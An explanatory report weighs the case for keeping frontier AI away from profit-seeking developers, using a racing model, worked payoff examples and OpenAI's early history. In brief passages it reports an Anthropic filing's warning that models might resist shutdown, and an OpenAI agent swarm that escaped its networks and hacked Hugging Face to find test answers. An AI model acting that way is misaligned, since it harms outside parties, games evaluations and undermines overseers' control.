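# Should powerful AI be kept away from profit-seeking developers? The argument and the case against it

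## The argument, its premises and the terms it uses

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies build most of it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States. These companies are profit-seeking developers, meaning that they owe their owners a financial return or in practice give them one. Since the 2010s, some researchers, campaigners and politicians have argued that such developers will take too many risks with a technology this powerful, and that charities, states or international bodies should control it instead. Their opponents reply that the danger does not come from profit, that non-commercial control has failed when tried, or that a single controller would itself be dangerous.

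On 26 October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed to sell its shares to the public. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that the company warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and put its expected value above $1 trillion. Four days later, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) called for the state to take over the AI companies. He likened AI to a weapon of mass destruction and said that it could not stay in the hands of a few oligarchs. The argument from Anthropic's warning to Ackerman's conclusion has several steps, and people who accept one often reject the next.

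### The four premises

1. Powerful AI could do catastrophic harm, most of it to outsiders.
2. Developers who seek profit will therefore take too few precautions, and will race one another.
3. Non-commercial controllers would do better.
4. Governments, founders or funders can in practice give such controllers charge of the technology, and the controllers can keep it.

Much of the support for premise 1 comes from the developers. According to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*, Anthropic told investors that its models might resist shutdown, that malicious users might develop weapons with them, and that flaws in one model might pass undetected into its successors. The company added that the damage from a single catastrophe might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. This evidence is limited because companies routinely list whatever might go wrong in a prospectus. The warning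 shows that Anthropic cannot rule out such harm, but it gives no probability. Some researchers do give one. Ackerman cites Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Ackerman also reports a common suspicion that such forecasts are meant to inflate share prices.

The part about outsiders (people who neither own the developer nor buy from it) is easier to accept. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* recounts an example. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped their networks and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source models, while looking for the answers to a test. The test was OpenAI's, but Hugging Face had to deal with the break-in.

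Premise 2 is a claim about incentives. An external cost is harm to people other than the one who chose to cause or risk it. A firm that makes its product safer for bystanders pays for the work but collects little of the benefit, so it does less than would be best for everyone. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) applies this reasoning to AI and adds that firms also have reason to skimp on safety when customers cannot tell how safe a product is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the incentive to invest in safety weakens further when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

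Competition adds to the pressure. In a race, each developer gives up safety or time for fear that another will reach the goal first. Theorists have modelled this formally since the 2010s. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in this report means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Definitions vary; OpenAI defines it as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The essay Keep the Future Human argues that AGI attracts companies because it could replace workers one for one. Labour costs make up a substantial share of a world economy of about $100 trillion, so a company that captured even a fraction of them would take in trillions of dollars a year.

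The premise holds even if every developer is scrupulous, since a scrupulous executive can also lose customers to a faster rival. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, does think badly of some of the people involved. He told The Guardian that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sam Altman understand the risks but would "rather have the money", as Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* reported.

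There is little direct evidence for it. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of the same review, direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking. The case rested instead on economic theory and on evidence from other industries, such as early commercial aviation, where airlines with low profit margins sometimes skimped on safety. Anthropic has said that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July 2026, but such a figure is hard to interpret without an estimate of how much would be enough.

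### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a company can earn $20 billion by releasing a new model, but the release has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The company is worth $1 trillion and can lose no more than that.

- The company's expected result: $20 billion − 1% × $1 trillion = a gain of $10 billion.
- Society's expected result: $20 billion − 1% × $10 trillion = a loss of $80 billion.

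(Society's sum includes the company's earnings, because the owners are members of society too. It leaves out whatever customers gain beyond the price they pay, which would have to exceed $80 billion to change the answer.)

The two results differ by $90 billion, which is 1% of the $9 trillion that the victims could never recover. External cost is half of the explanation. If no law made the company pay for harm to others, it would ignore the danger and expect the full $20 billion. Liability law makes the company pay for some of the harm, but only until it has nothing left, and under limited liability its shareholders lose no more than they invested. Lawyers call an injurer "judgment-proof" if it lacks the assets to compensate its victims in full, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the term to frontier AI. If the company could pay the whole $10 trillion, its calculation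 would match society's and it would withhold the model.

On the same figures, the company may skip precautions that would benefit society. Suppose that a delay for extra testing would halve the risk, which is worth $50 billion to society and $5 billion to the company. Suppose also that a rival with an equally useful and perfectly safe product would take $10 billion of the company's sales during the delay. Society loses nothing when customers switch to the rival, but the company would give up $10 billion to save $5 billion, so it skips the tests. More generally, this company profits from any release with less than a 2% chance of disaster, while society benefits only if the chance is below 0.2%.

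A value of $1 trillion is realistic, since investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). The result depends on the size and likelihood of the harm, which nobody knows. If the worst case were $1 trillion and the courts made the company pay all of it, the gap would vanish. The argument therefore depends on harms larger than a developer can pay for, a possibility that *From Principles to Rules* (2024) raises.

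### From incentives to ownership

If premises 1 and 2 are both true, somebody should correct the developers' incentives, but it does not yet follow that anybody should take the technology away from them. Hinton, despite his contempt, asks for a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, to which companies would have to show that a model does more good than harm before releasing it. *From Principles to Rules* also argues from skewed incentives and external costs to regulation. Other writers would fix liability law or make insurance compulsory.

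The rest of the argument therefore depends on premises 3 and 4. Premise 3 is based on the idea that a body with no owners to pay can turn down a profitable release, and that a public body answers, at least formally, to many of the people whom an accident would hurt. In the invented example, a charity could not pay $10 trillion any more than the company could. If it kept the model back, it would do so because its directors treated outsiders' losses as their own concern, and premise 3 relies on the uncertain assumption that they would. A change of control makes sense only if the new controller would do better than a decently regulated company, not just an unregulated one.

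Some advocates want public control for reasons unrelated to safety. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont argues that AI companies built their models from humanity's books, code and conversations, so the public has a claim to own a share. A reader could reject premise 2 and still find this argument persuasive.

The conclusion has several versions, some stronger than others. In the strong version, no company may build frontier AI. Ackerman's call for nationalisation falls under this version. Nationalisation means that a state takes ownership of a company or controlling authority over it.

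Weaker versions of the argument leave companies a role. One would let them build frontier AI as long as a non-commercial body makes the final decisions. Sanders's plan is roughly of this type. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), which is hostile to the plan, describes it as a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares to a government-run fund with votes, board seats and the power to block decisions. Private investors would keep the other half, though the veto brings the plan close to nationalisation. Another version would let companies build any AI below a certain level of capability and reserve everything above it for non-commercial bodies. That requires a measure of capability that developers cannot easily game, and somebody to enforce the limit.

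The strong version relies on premise 4 more than the other versions do, because it fails if even one company, at home or abroad, keeps building. A non-commercial overseer needs to find less money, because investors still supply it, but the overseer then faces the commercial pressure that premise 2 describes.

In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) uses "nationalisation" more broadly, to include subsidies, procurement, export controls and small shareholdings, and so concludes that the nationalisation of AI has already begun. One of his examples is a 5% government stake that OpenAI has reportedly discussed. A minority shareholding of that kind does not let a state direct the company, so this report does not count it as nationalisation.

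### Kinds of controller

In an ordinary company, the directors answer to the shareholders. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. He says Musk's price was so high that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police public debate. His remarks appear in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News.

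A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI both have this form, so both are still profit-seeking developers. The form gives directors room to refuse an offer like Musk's, but it doesn't specify how much profit they should give up, and public benefit is much harder to measure than earnings.

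Some companies add a guardian, a body without a financial stake that can overrule the investors. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees elect three of the seven directors. Other shareholders elect another three, and the founders hold 50.1% of those shareholders' votes. The seventh seat therefore determines whether Anthropic is under non-commercial control. The trust nominates that director, but the appointment needs the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control.

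A charity, or nonprofit in American usage, has no owners, so nobody can claim its surplus. It may oversee a company or develop AI itself. LawZero, for example, is trying to develop safer AI by a different method of training, as its scientific director, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, explained in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

A state can develop AI through a ministry, a laboratory or a company it owns, and an alliance of states can set up a joint body by treaty. Either could run a centralised project, a single organisation that does all frontier AI development for the country or the alliance. Charities, states and international bodies count as non-commercial developers only while they owe nobody a financial return. A public fund that pays citizens dividends out of AI profits is hard to classify, because it gives voters and the politicians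 they elect an interest in earnings that caution might reduce.

### Which objection concerns which premise

The main objections grant premise 1 and dispute one of the others.

Critics of premise 2 point out that rivalry and ambition exist without profit. *Keep the Future Human*, which opposes the race by both companies and countries, describes military leaders who ask how to get AGI first. Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, also lists countries as well as corporations among the self-interested parties. If a state owned the developer in the invented example and counted only the quarter of the harm that would fall on its own citizens, its expected loss would be $25 billion against earnings of $20 billion, so it would hold the model back. If it also valued a lead over a rival state at $10 billion, it would go ahead, and the world's expected loss would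 still be $80 billion.

A separate objection to premise 2 is that developers can profit from being careful. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a market in which business customers pay more for access to safer AI, so the provider earns money by investing in safety. The model leaves out catastrophic risks. Anthropic told investors that a serious accident with any company's frontier AI could damage Anthropic's own business through public backlash and new regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This gives developers a real motive for caution, but the motive is weaker because the firm that causes the accident shares the backlash with its competitors.

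Critics of premise 3 say that public controllers have failings too. Kalash, who favours limited public stakes, warns of governments becoming shareholder, customer and regulator of the same firm. Critics also worry about concentration of control, where very few people decide how the most powerful AI is built and used. A government might be careful about accidents and still use the technology against its opponents. Broader opposition to state control is also common. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), treats the present demands for it as the latest of many, with similar ones made during every major technological revolution.

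The objection to premise 4 is that non-commercial bodies lack the money or the authority. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and has commitments for computing power of roughly $800 billion, sums that few charities could approach. Money might not be enough. *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?* presents a model in which a well-meaning developer with willing funders still cannot minimise the harm from its for-profit rivals' products. Keeping control is a further problem. According to Fortune (2026), only three companies have ever installed guardians able to override investors; one of these arrangements failed spectacularly, another has already broken down once, and the third is Anthropic's.

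These objections are stronger against some controllers than others. A state can raise taxes and ban rivals within its borders, which removes much of the difficulty with premise 4, but critics of premise 3 worry about those same powers. A charity's power is less worrying, but it has less money and authority than a state. An alliance could bind more of the world's developers than any single state, if its members could agree to form it.

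## 2013 to 2018: a model of racing developers, and a charity founded to compete with Google

Premise 2 claims, in part, that developers give up safety to stay ahead of one another. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this claim into a small mathematical model. In 2015 a group of technologists founded OpenAI as a charity, largely because they did not want Google to build AGI first. The model helps show when such a charity would reduce the danger and when it would add to it.

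### How the race model works

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Only the winner's precautions then affect the outcome. Its AI works as intended with probability s, and otherwise there is a disaster.

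Each team tries to maximise its expected payoff, which is:

- 1 if its own AI succeeds;
- 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it;
- 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds.

The letter e stands for "enmity", which is how much a team minds another team winning. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

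Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is high, but when µ is low a team can gain a lot by skimping on precautions. When µ is close to 0, the teams take no precautions at all.

In the model's Nash equilibrium, no team would gain by changing its choice alone. The model is easiest to follow when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose that one of n teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting another team win. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases its AI is now less safe, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(e × n). If µ/(e × n) is more than 1, every team chooses total safety. Otherwise, safety falls as enmity or the number of teams rises.

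Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ = 2:

| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

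More enmity never makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, but they can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one, so adding teams lowers the risk if ability matters enough. At µ = 4 and e = 0.5, for example, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

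"Racing to the Precipice" reports the surprising result that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to take risks. More information doesn't always increase the danger, though. When µ and enmity are both low, the race can be safer if every team knows all the teams' capabilities than if each knows only its own.

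### Two teams that know each other's strength

Suppose there are two teams, and the leader's capability exceeds its rival's by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can win only by choosing a safety level below s − D, which gives it an expected payoff of just under s − D. If the rival accepts defeat, its expected payoff is s × (1 − e). It will accept defeat as long as s × (1 − e) is at least s − D, which simplifies to s being no more than D/e. So the leader can choose a safety level as high as D/e, up to a maximum of 1, and still win, which is the formula in the paper.

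With D = 0.2:

- At e = 0.2 the leader can afford total safety, and the chance of disaster is 0%.
- At e = 0.5 it can afford 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.
- At e = 1 it can afford 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

(To check the middle case: the rival would need to go below 0.2 to win, for a payoff of just under 0.2. Accepting defeat pays 0.4 × 0.5, which is 0.2, so it has no reason to undercut.)

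The technology and the size of the lead (D) are the same in each case, and only how much the loser minds losing (e) changes. However conscientious the leader is, if it takes more care than D/e, its rival will overtake it and take less care.

The model assumes that safety and speed trade off one for one, that each team chooses once, and that a disaster is equally bad for every team. It is useful for showing the direction of each factor's effect, but none of these percentages is a forecast.

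### Does profit make the race worse?

The model does not include profit. Armstrong and colleagues once describe a project that works as "successful and profitable", but the formulas would be the same if the teams were ministries or charities. The model also leaves out external costs, because it has no bystanders and the teams want to avoid a disaster for their own sake. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model with firms in place of teams and reaches the same result, a race to the bottom on safety.

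This counts against the view that removing shareholders would remove the danger, but profit could still raise the risk by increasing enmity, one of the model's inputs. A developer's enmity is the difference in value to it between winning and seeing a rival win, divided by the difference between winning and a disaster. If a disaster is worth 0 to a developer, a rival's success 50 and its own success 100, its enmity is 50/100, or 0.5. If the winner can keep a fortune, so that its own success is worth 250, enmity rises to 200/250, or 0.8. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster then goes from 60% to 75%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a later economic model of the AI race, credits the 2013 model with showing that the value of arriving first can weaken safety incentives.

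But a winner might keep things other than money. Rival states, a scientist who wants the glory, or a philanthropist who trusts nobody else with the technology may also have high enmity. A shareholder might mind losing less than any of them, since he can own shares in both companies. So seeking profit gives a developer more enmity than one who is happy for anyone to succeed, but developers that happy to lose may be rare outside companies too.

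Large expected profits attract investors, who can pay for more teams. But a charity that enters the race to counter those teams also increases the number of teams competing.

As remedies, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations and groups, sharing technology, agreeing on common aims and merging projects. Companies could in principle do all of these, though a merger of competitors might break competition law.

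### DeepMind inside Google

OpenAI's founders wanted to compete with DeepMind, a London laboratory that aimed to build AGI. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million, according to *DeepMind and Google*, an article in the magazine 1843. Early investors, including Peter Thiel, made a 5,000% return.

When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google, they did not mean to give up control of AGI. Its head, Demis Hassabis, tried to protect its independence with internal safeguards, including an ethics board controlled by him and his original team rather than Google, according to Futurism's account of the 1843 article. Outsiders could not tell whether the board did anything. The Guardian asked DeepMind and Google several times who sat on it and got one answer on the record. In January 2016, Hassabis said that the board had met and was progressing very well, and that its business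 was confidential.

The founders also spent years asking Google for more independence. According to Techyes, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, they suggested a legal structure like a nonprofit's because they thought no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. Another option was a partial spin-out (Singh, 2021, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*). Google ended the talks in April 2021. Hassabis told his staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review their research and its uses (Slashdot, 2021, *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*).

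This episode shows how hard it is to satisfy the part of premise 4 that concerns keeping control. Once Google owned DeepMind, any further independence needed Google's consent, and Google had no reason to give it. The episode is much less relevant to premise 2, because a dispute over who should be in charge is not evidence that Google took more risks than an independent DeepMind would have.

### Why OpenAI began as a charity

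On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he thought humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit to hold the technology on behalf of the world. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects this and later emails, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and the company's own publications.

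By June Altman had a plan for a foundation to own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz would decide what that meant when it was unclear. The researchers would get shares in Y Combinator's start-ups, so that they could become rich without their wealth depending on what they built. In the race model, this reduces the private prize for winning. In November Altman added that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

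Musk had agreed to the June plan but doubted the November one. He thought paying people partly in Y Combinator stock muddied their incentives, and that an ordinary company alongside a nonprofit would probably be better. He also wanted to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, to avoid "sounding hopeless" next to Google or Facebook, and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't provide.

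The founders announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015. Three days earlier, Musk and Altman had exchanged drafts of the opening statement, both describing a nonprofit "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns". In his draft, Altman concluded that OpenAI could therefore focus on doing the most good for people and spreading AI as widely as possible. OpenAI similarly described its goal in its official filings for 2016 and 2017 as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", according to Fortune (2026).

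One argument here is that a laboratory with no owners to pay can do what is best for everybody, which is close to premise 3. The other is that no small group should control AI. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, a later protest against OpenAI's restructuring, describes the founding as an attempt to solve the problem of profit-driven AGI development. That fits the public statement well, but the private emails contain more about control than about profit. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Two months later he wrote that he and the others had created OpenAI to keep AI's power widely distributed, out of the hands of any one company or person. He would presumably have had the same fear if a charity had owned DeepMind.

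OpenAI was also racing from its first day. On the morning of the announcement, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone who had agreed to join, and he asked Musk whether he could raise salaries by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. By February a member of the founding team earned $275,000 plus stock, and Greg Brockman, another founder, reported that one colleague had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. Musk told Brockman to offer more, since they would either hire the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind". Musk also wanted a significant result within six to nine months. So OpenAI was under pressure to compete even without shareholders. However, these emails are about hiring and speed, and they don't show OpenAI skipping any particular precaution to keep up.

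### The Charter and the promise to stop competing

OpenAI addressed the danger of a race more directly in its Charter, a statement of principles covered in The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (April 2018). OpenAI said that its primary fiduciary duty, meaning its obligation to act in someone else's interest, was to humanity. It promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power" and to keep conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders from compromising the benefit to everyone.

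OpenAI also said it was worried that the late stages of AGI development would become a race without enough time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI said it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

If OpenAI kept this promise, it would address what makes the two-team race dangerous. The leader can be careful when the team behind it is willing to lose, and by making the promise OpenAI announced that it was willing. Brockman had already expressed this attitude in a January 2018 email to Musk, writing that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI needed to communicate a "better red than dead" outlook. The cold-war slogan meant that it was better to live under communism than to die in a nuclear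 war, so it fairly describes enmity below 1.

The promise depended on OpenAI's own judgement of whether the other project was safe and had the right values, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. The obvious candidate was DeepMind, but in 2017 two of OpenAI's founders told Musk that they shared his fear that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship". Founders who feared this were unlikely to consider DeepMind value-aligned, so the promise was weakest against the competitor that OpenAI existed to beat. It might have worked better between two laboratories that trusted each other, though they would have needed it less. Index.vn reported that the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 leave the promise out.

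### The objection that a new laboratory adds a racer

In the race model, an extra team usually raises the risk, which critics of OpenAI's founding can cite as an objection. But the effect depends on where the newcomer ends up in the race and how much it minds losing.

Suppose that Google leads its nearest commercial rival by 0.4, and that both have an enmity of 0.5. Google can afford safety of 0.8, so the risk is 20%. A charity now enters, 0.2 behind Google. If it minds losing as much as the others do, Google can afford only 0.4 and the risk jumps to 60%. If the charity's enmity is 0.25 or less, the risk stays at 20%, because the charity would rather lose to a careful Google than win carelessly. (This lets enmity differ between teams, a refinement that Armstrong and colleagues mention but do not work out.)

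Leading the race would not solve the charity's problem. If it were 0.2 ahead of Google, it could win only with a safety level of 0.4 or less, because Google, with its enmity of 0.5, would undercut anything higher. The leader's good intentions don't help much when the team behind is desperate to win. A charity that didn't care who won would do better to stand aside, which would bring the risk back down to 20%, but OpenAI had promised to do that only for projects that were ahead of it.

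Altman replied that AI was coming anyway, so the choice was whether OpenAI would join the race. OpenAI also argued in its Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge to influence what happened, and that advocacy alone would not be enough.

The model cannot settle this, because it assumes that every successful AI is equally good for the world. If OpenAI's success would have been much better for humanity than Google's, some extra risk of disaster might have been worth accepting. But every team can reason this way about itself, and a team that does has high enmity. A charity becomes a more dangerous competitor as it grows more convinced that only it can be trusted. For the reply to work, OpenAI would have needed to be both better than Google and relaxed about losing to it, but Musk does not sound relaxed in his emails about DeepMind.

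### The objection that openness spreads the danger

OpenAI also sought to counter concentrated power by sharing its research. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) described a disagreement over this among people working on AI safety, many of whom feared that a few people would control AGI and its values.

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) gave the critics' case its fullest treatment. It argues that openness would put more developers near the front of the race, because developers with the same algorithms differ mainly in their computing power and data. This would harm safety in two ways. First, the leader could no longer pause. If it needed six months to test a way of controlling its AI after finishing the rest of the system, it would lose its lead by waiting, since among many competitors there would probably be one that did not wait. Second, the leader could no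 longer use a precaution that made its AI worse. A developer with a large lead might accept a safe AI that ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one for a while, but a developer in a close race couldn't.

In the model's two-team case, with enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80% if openness cuts the lead from 0.2 to 0.1.

Bostrom thought that sharing more basic research would probably do some good in the short and medium term. In the long term, he favoured openness about safety techniques and a developer's goals, but worried about openness in source code, science and possibly capabilities. He also accepted part of the case for OpenAI, agreeing that a closer race makes it less likely that one developer gets far enough ahead to keep the benefits for itself. He quoted Musk's view that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible.

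Brockman offered a related defence to a magazine's fact-checker in March 2016. He wrote that many agents with about the same abilities could keep any one bad actor in check. Bostrom was sceptical of a similar idea, that many AIs would keep one another under control, because AIs built from the same published code might all have the same flaw, and nothing guarantees that a group of AIs would act in people's interests. He pointed out that competition among many humans had done little to protect other hominid species.

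OpenAI's leaders had by then privately given up much of the argument. In January 2016, somebody whose name is redacted wrote to Musk that his approach might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied to Musk that it would make sense to become less open as AGI came closer. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should share in the benefits, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing it was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI made a similar point publicly in the Charter, saying it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

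This is a reasonable reply to Bostrom, but it removes OpenAI's best protection against concentration of control. If the most powerful system stays inside the laboratory, the public depends on whoever runs the laboratory. Openness might not have protected the public for long, though. Bostrom noted that when everybody has the algorithms, influence goes to whoever has the most computing power. OpenAI had 600 graphics processors (the chips used to train AI) in July 2017, when Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, another of Google's AI teams, had around 100,000.

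### The objection that a charity can serve one person

The shortage of chips soon led to a dispute about control. Sutskever wanted 5,000 processors as soon as possible, at a cost of up to $12 million plus $5 million to $6 million a year to run them, and thought AGI might eventually need up to $10 billion in hardware. Brockman reported after a meeting that Musk thought a nonprofit had definitely been right early on but might not be right any more, and that he and Sutskever agreed. Musk also forwarded Brockman an article about China's AI plans and warned that the Chinese would do whatever it took to get what OpenAI developed. Brockman replied on 21 July 2017 with a three-stage plan: a research nonprofit until the end of the year, a for-profit research and hardware company from 2018, and a "government project" at some unspecified date.

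The founders then negotiated over who would control the for-profit company. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the role of chief executive. OpenAI published this account, with emails it had selected, while Musk was suing it. In one of the emails, Musk said he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew. With sixteen directors, he said, he would have about 25% of the influence, which was the least he could be comfortable with.

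On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't want such control, but the negotiation had convinced them that it mattered a great deal to him, and they thought he might not give it up later. They reminded him that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an AGI dictatorship and that he feared one under Hassabis, so they thought it was a bad idea "to create a structure where you could become a dictator if you ...". They also asked Altman why he cared so much about the title of chief executive, and whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

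Musk replied within minutes that he had had enough. He said they could leave and start something of their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to staying. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. In a separate account, OpenAI says that Reid Hoffman, another donor, stepped in to cover salaries and operations.

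This story gives some support to the case for nonprofits. Musk could have gained lasting control through shares, which a charity doesn't have. Sutskever and Brockman also admitted that the thought of a financial return in two or three years had influenced them, and that they had not pressed the question of control because they expected their own shares to be good enough. This is a small piece of direct evidence for premise 2, and it is unusual in coming from the people with the incentive. The two also objected to Musk's idea of buying a chip company through Tesla, his car company, because Tesla's duty to its shareholders did not match OpenAI's mission.

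On the other side, the charity had given one donor, Musk, enough power to put its payroll in doubt with a single email, and its legal form did little to check him. Sutskever and Brockman wrote that the nonprofit had succeeded because Altman acted as a "genuine counterbalance" to Musk, and that they themselves were much worse at it. That safeguard depended on Altman and Musk both staying and continuing to disagree.

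On 31 January 2018, Musk told the others that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google", and that the only ways forward he could see were a major expansion of OpenAI, of Tesla's AI work, or of both. Brockman wanted OpenAI to expand and try its best to remain a nonprofit, because its "biggest tool" was the moral high ground. After talking to possible funders, he reported an appetite for donations and a "very large appetite" for investments. Musk left the board in February. In December he wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

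## 2019 to 2026: OpenAI's passage from charity to company

After leaving OpenAI, Musk told those still there that it needed billions of dollars a year, and they did not disagree. On 11 March 2019 they announced OpenAI LP, a company that could take investors' money while the charity stayed in charge. Over the next seven years the charity gave up its claim to all profits above a fixed limit and came close to giving up control of the company too. It still has the legal right to choose the company's directors, largely because two state attorneys general pressed for it to keep that right.

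### The capped-profit company

OpenAI (2019) said it had decided to grow much faster than it first planned, because the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power. It knew of no existing legal form that would let it raise enough capital and still serve its mission, so it invented one. Investors and staff would hold stakes in the company that could pay out only up to a limit, and anything beyond that would belong to the charity.

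For the first investors the limit was 100 times what they had put in. Suppose that one of them invested $10 million:

- If the stake earned $400 million, the investor would keep it all and the charity would get nothing.
- If it earned $1 billion, the investor would still keep it all but would have reached the cap, as TechCrunch calculated at the time.
- If it earned $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the charity would get $2 billion.

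TechCrunch reported worries that a company with such a high cap on investors' returns might turn out no different from other AI start-ups. OpenAI replied that the cap matched the risk its first investors were taking, and that if it succeeded, it would create orders of magnitude more value than it owed them.

The cap also affects how much risk an investor wants the company to take. Suppose the same investor can choose between a careful release, which will certainly make the stake worth $1 billion, and a rushed one with an even chance of $3 billion or nothing. Without a cap, the rushed release is worth $1.5 billion on average, so the investor prefers it. With the cap, the rushed release has an even chance of paying $1 billion or nothing, so it averages $500 million and the investor prefers the careful one. But if both releases' payoffs are ten times smaller, the careful release pays $100 million,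 the rushed one averages $150 million, and the cap makes no difference. So the cap could reduce investors' appetite for risk only after OpenAI had succeeded on an enormous scale, and until then they had the same incentives as other shareholders.

OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* reports that OpenAI negotiated these caps one investor at a time, and quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now". But in 2023 The Economist reported that OpenAI had changed the rules so that the first investors' cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a rate that would double it in about four years.

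On paper, the charity's board controlled the company. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Only a minority of the directors could hold a financial stake at one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including any payout.

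These rules were a serious attempt to deal with premise 2, since the people making the most dangerous decisions would not profit from them. But the rules covered only the directors' money. Most of the staff now worked for the company, and OpenAI had offered "startup-like equity" to attract them.

### Microsoft's money

In March 2019 OpenAI said it was working only on new technology, not commercial products, and hoped to work out how to earn a return once it had created safe AGI. In July it accepted $1 billion from Microsoft and made Microsoft its preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that this did not contradict OpenAI's founding philosophy. He said OpenAI could license a technology but did not have to, and would refuse if a licence went against its mission.

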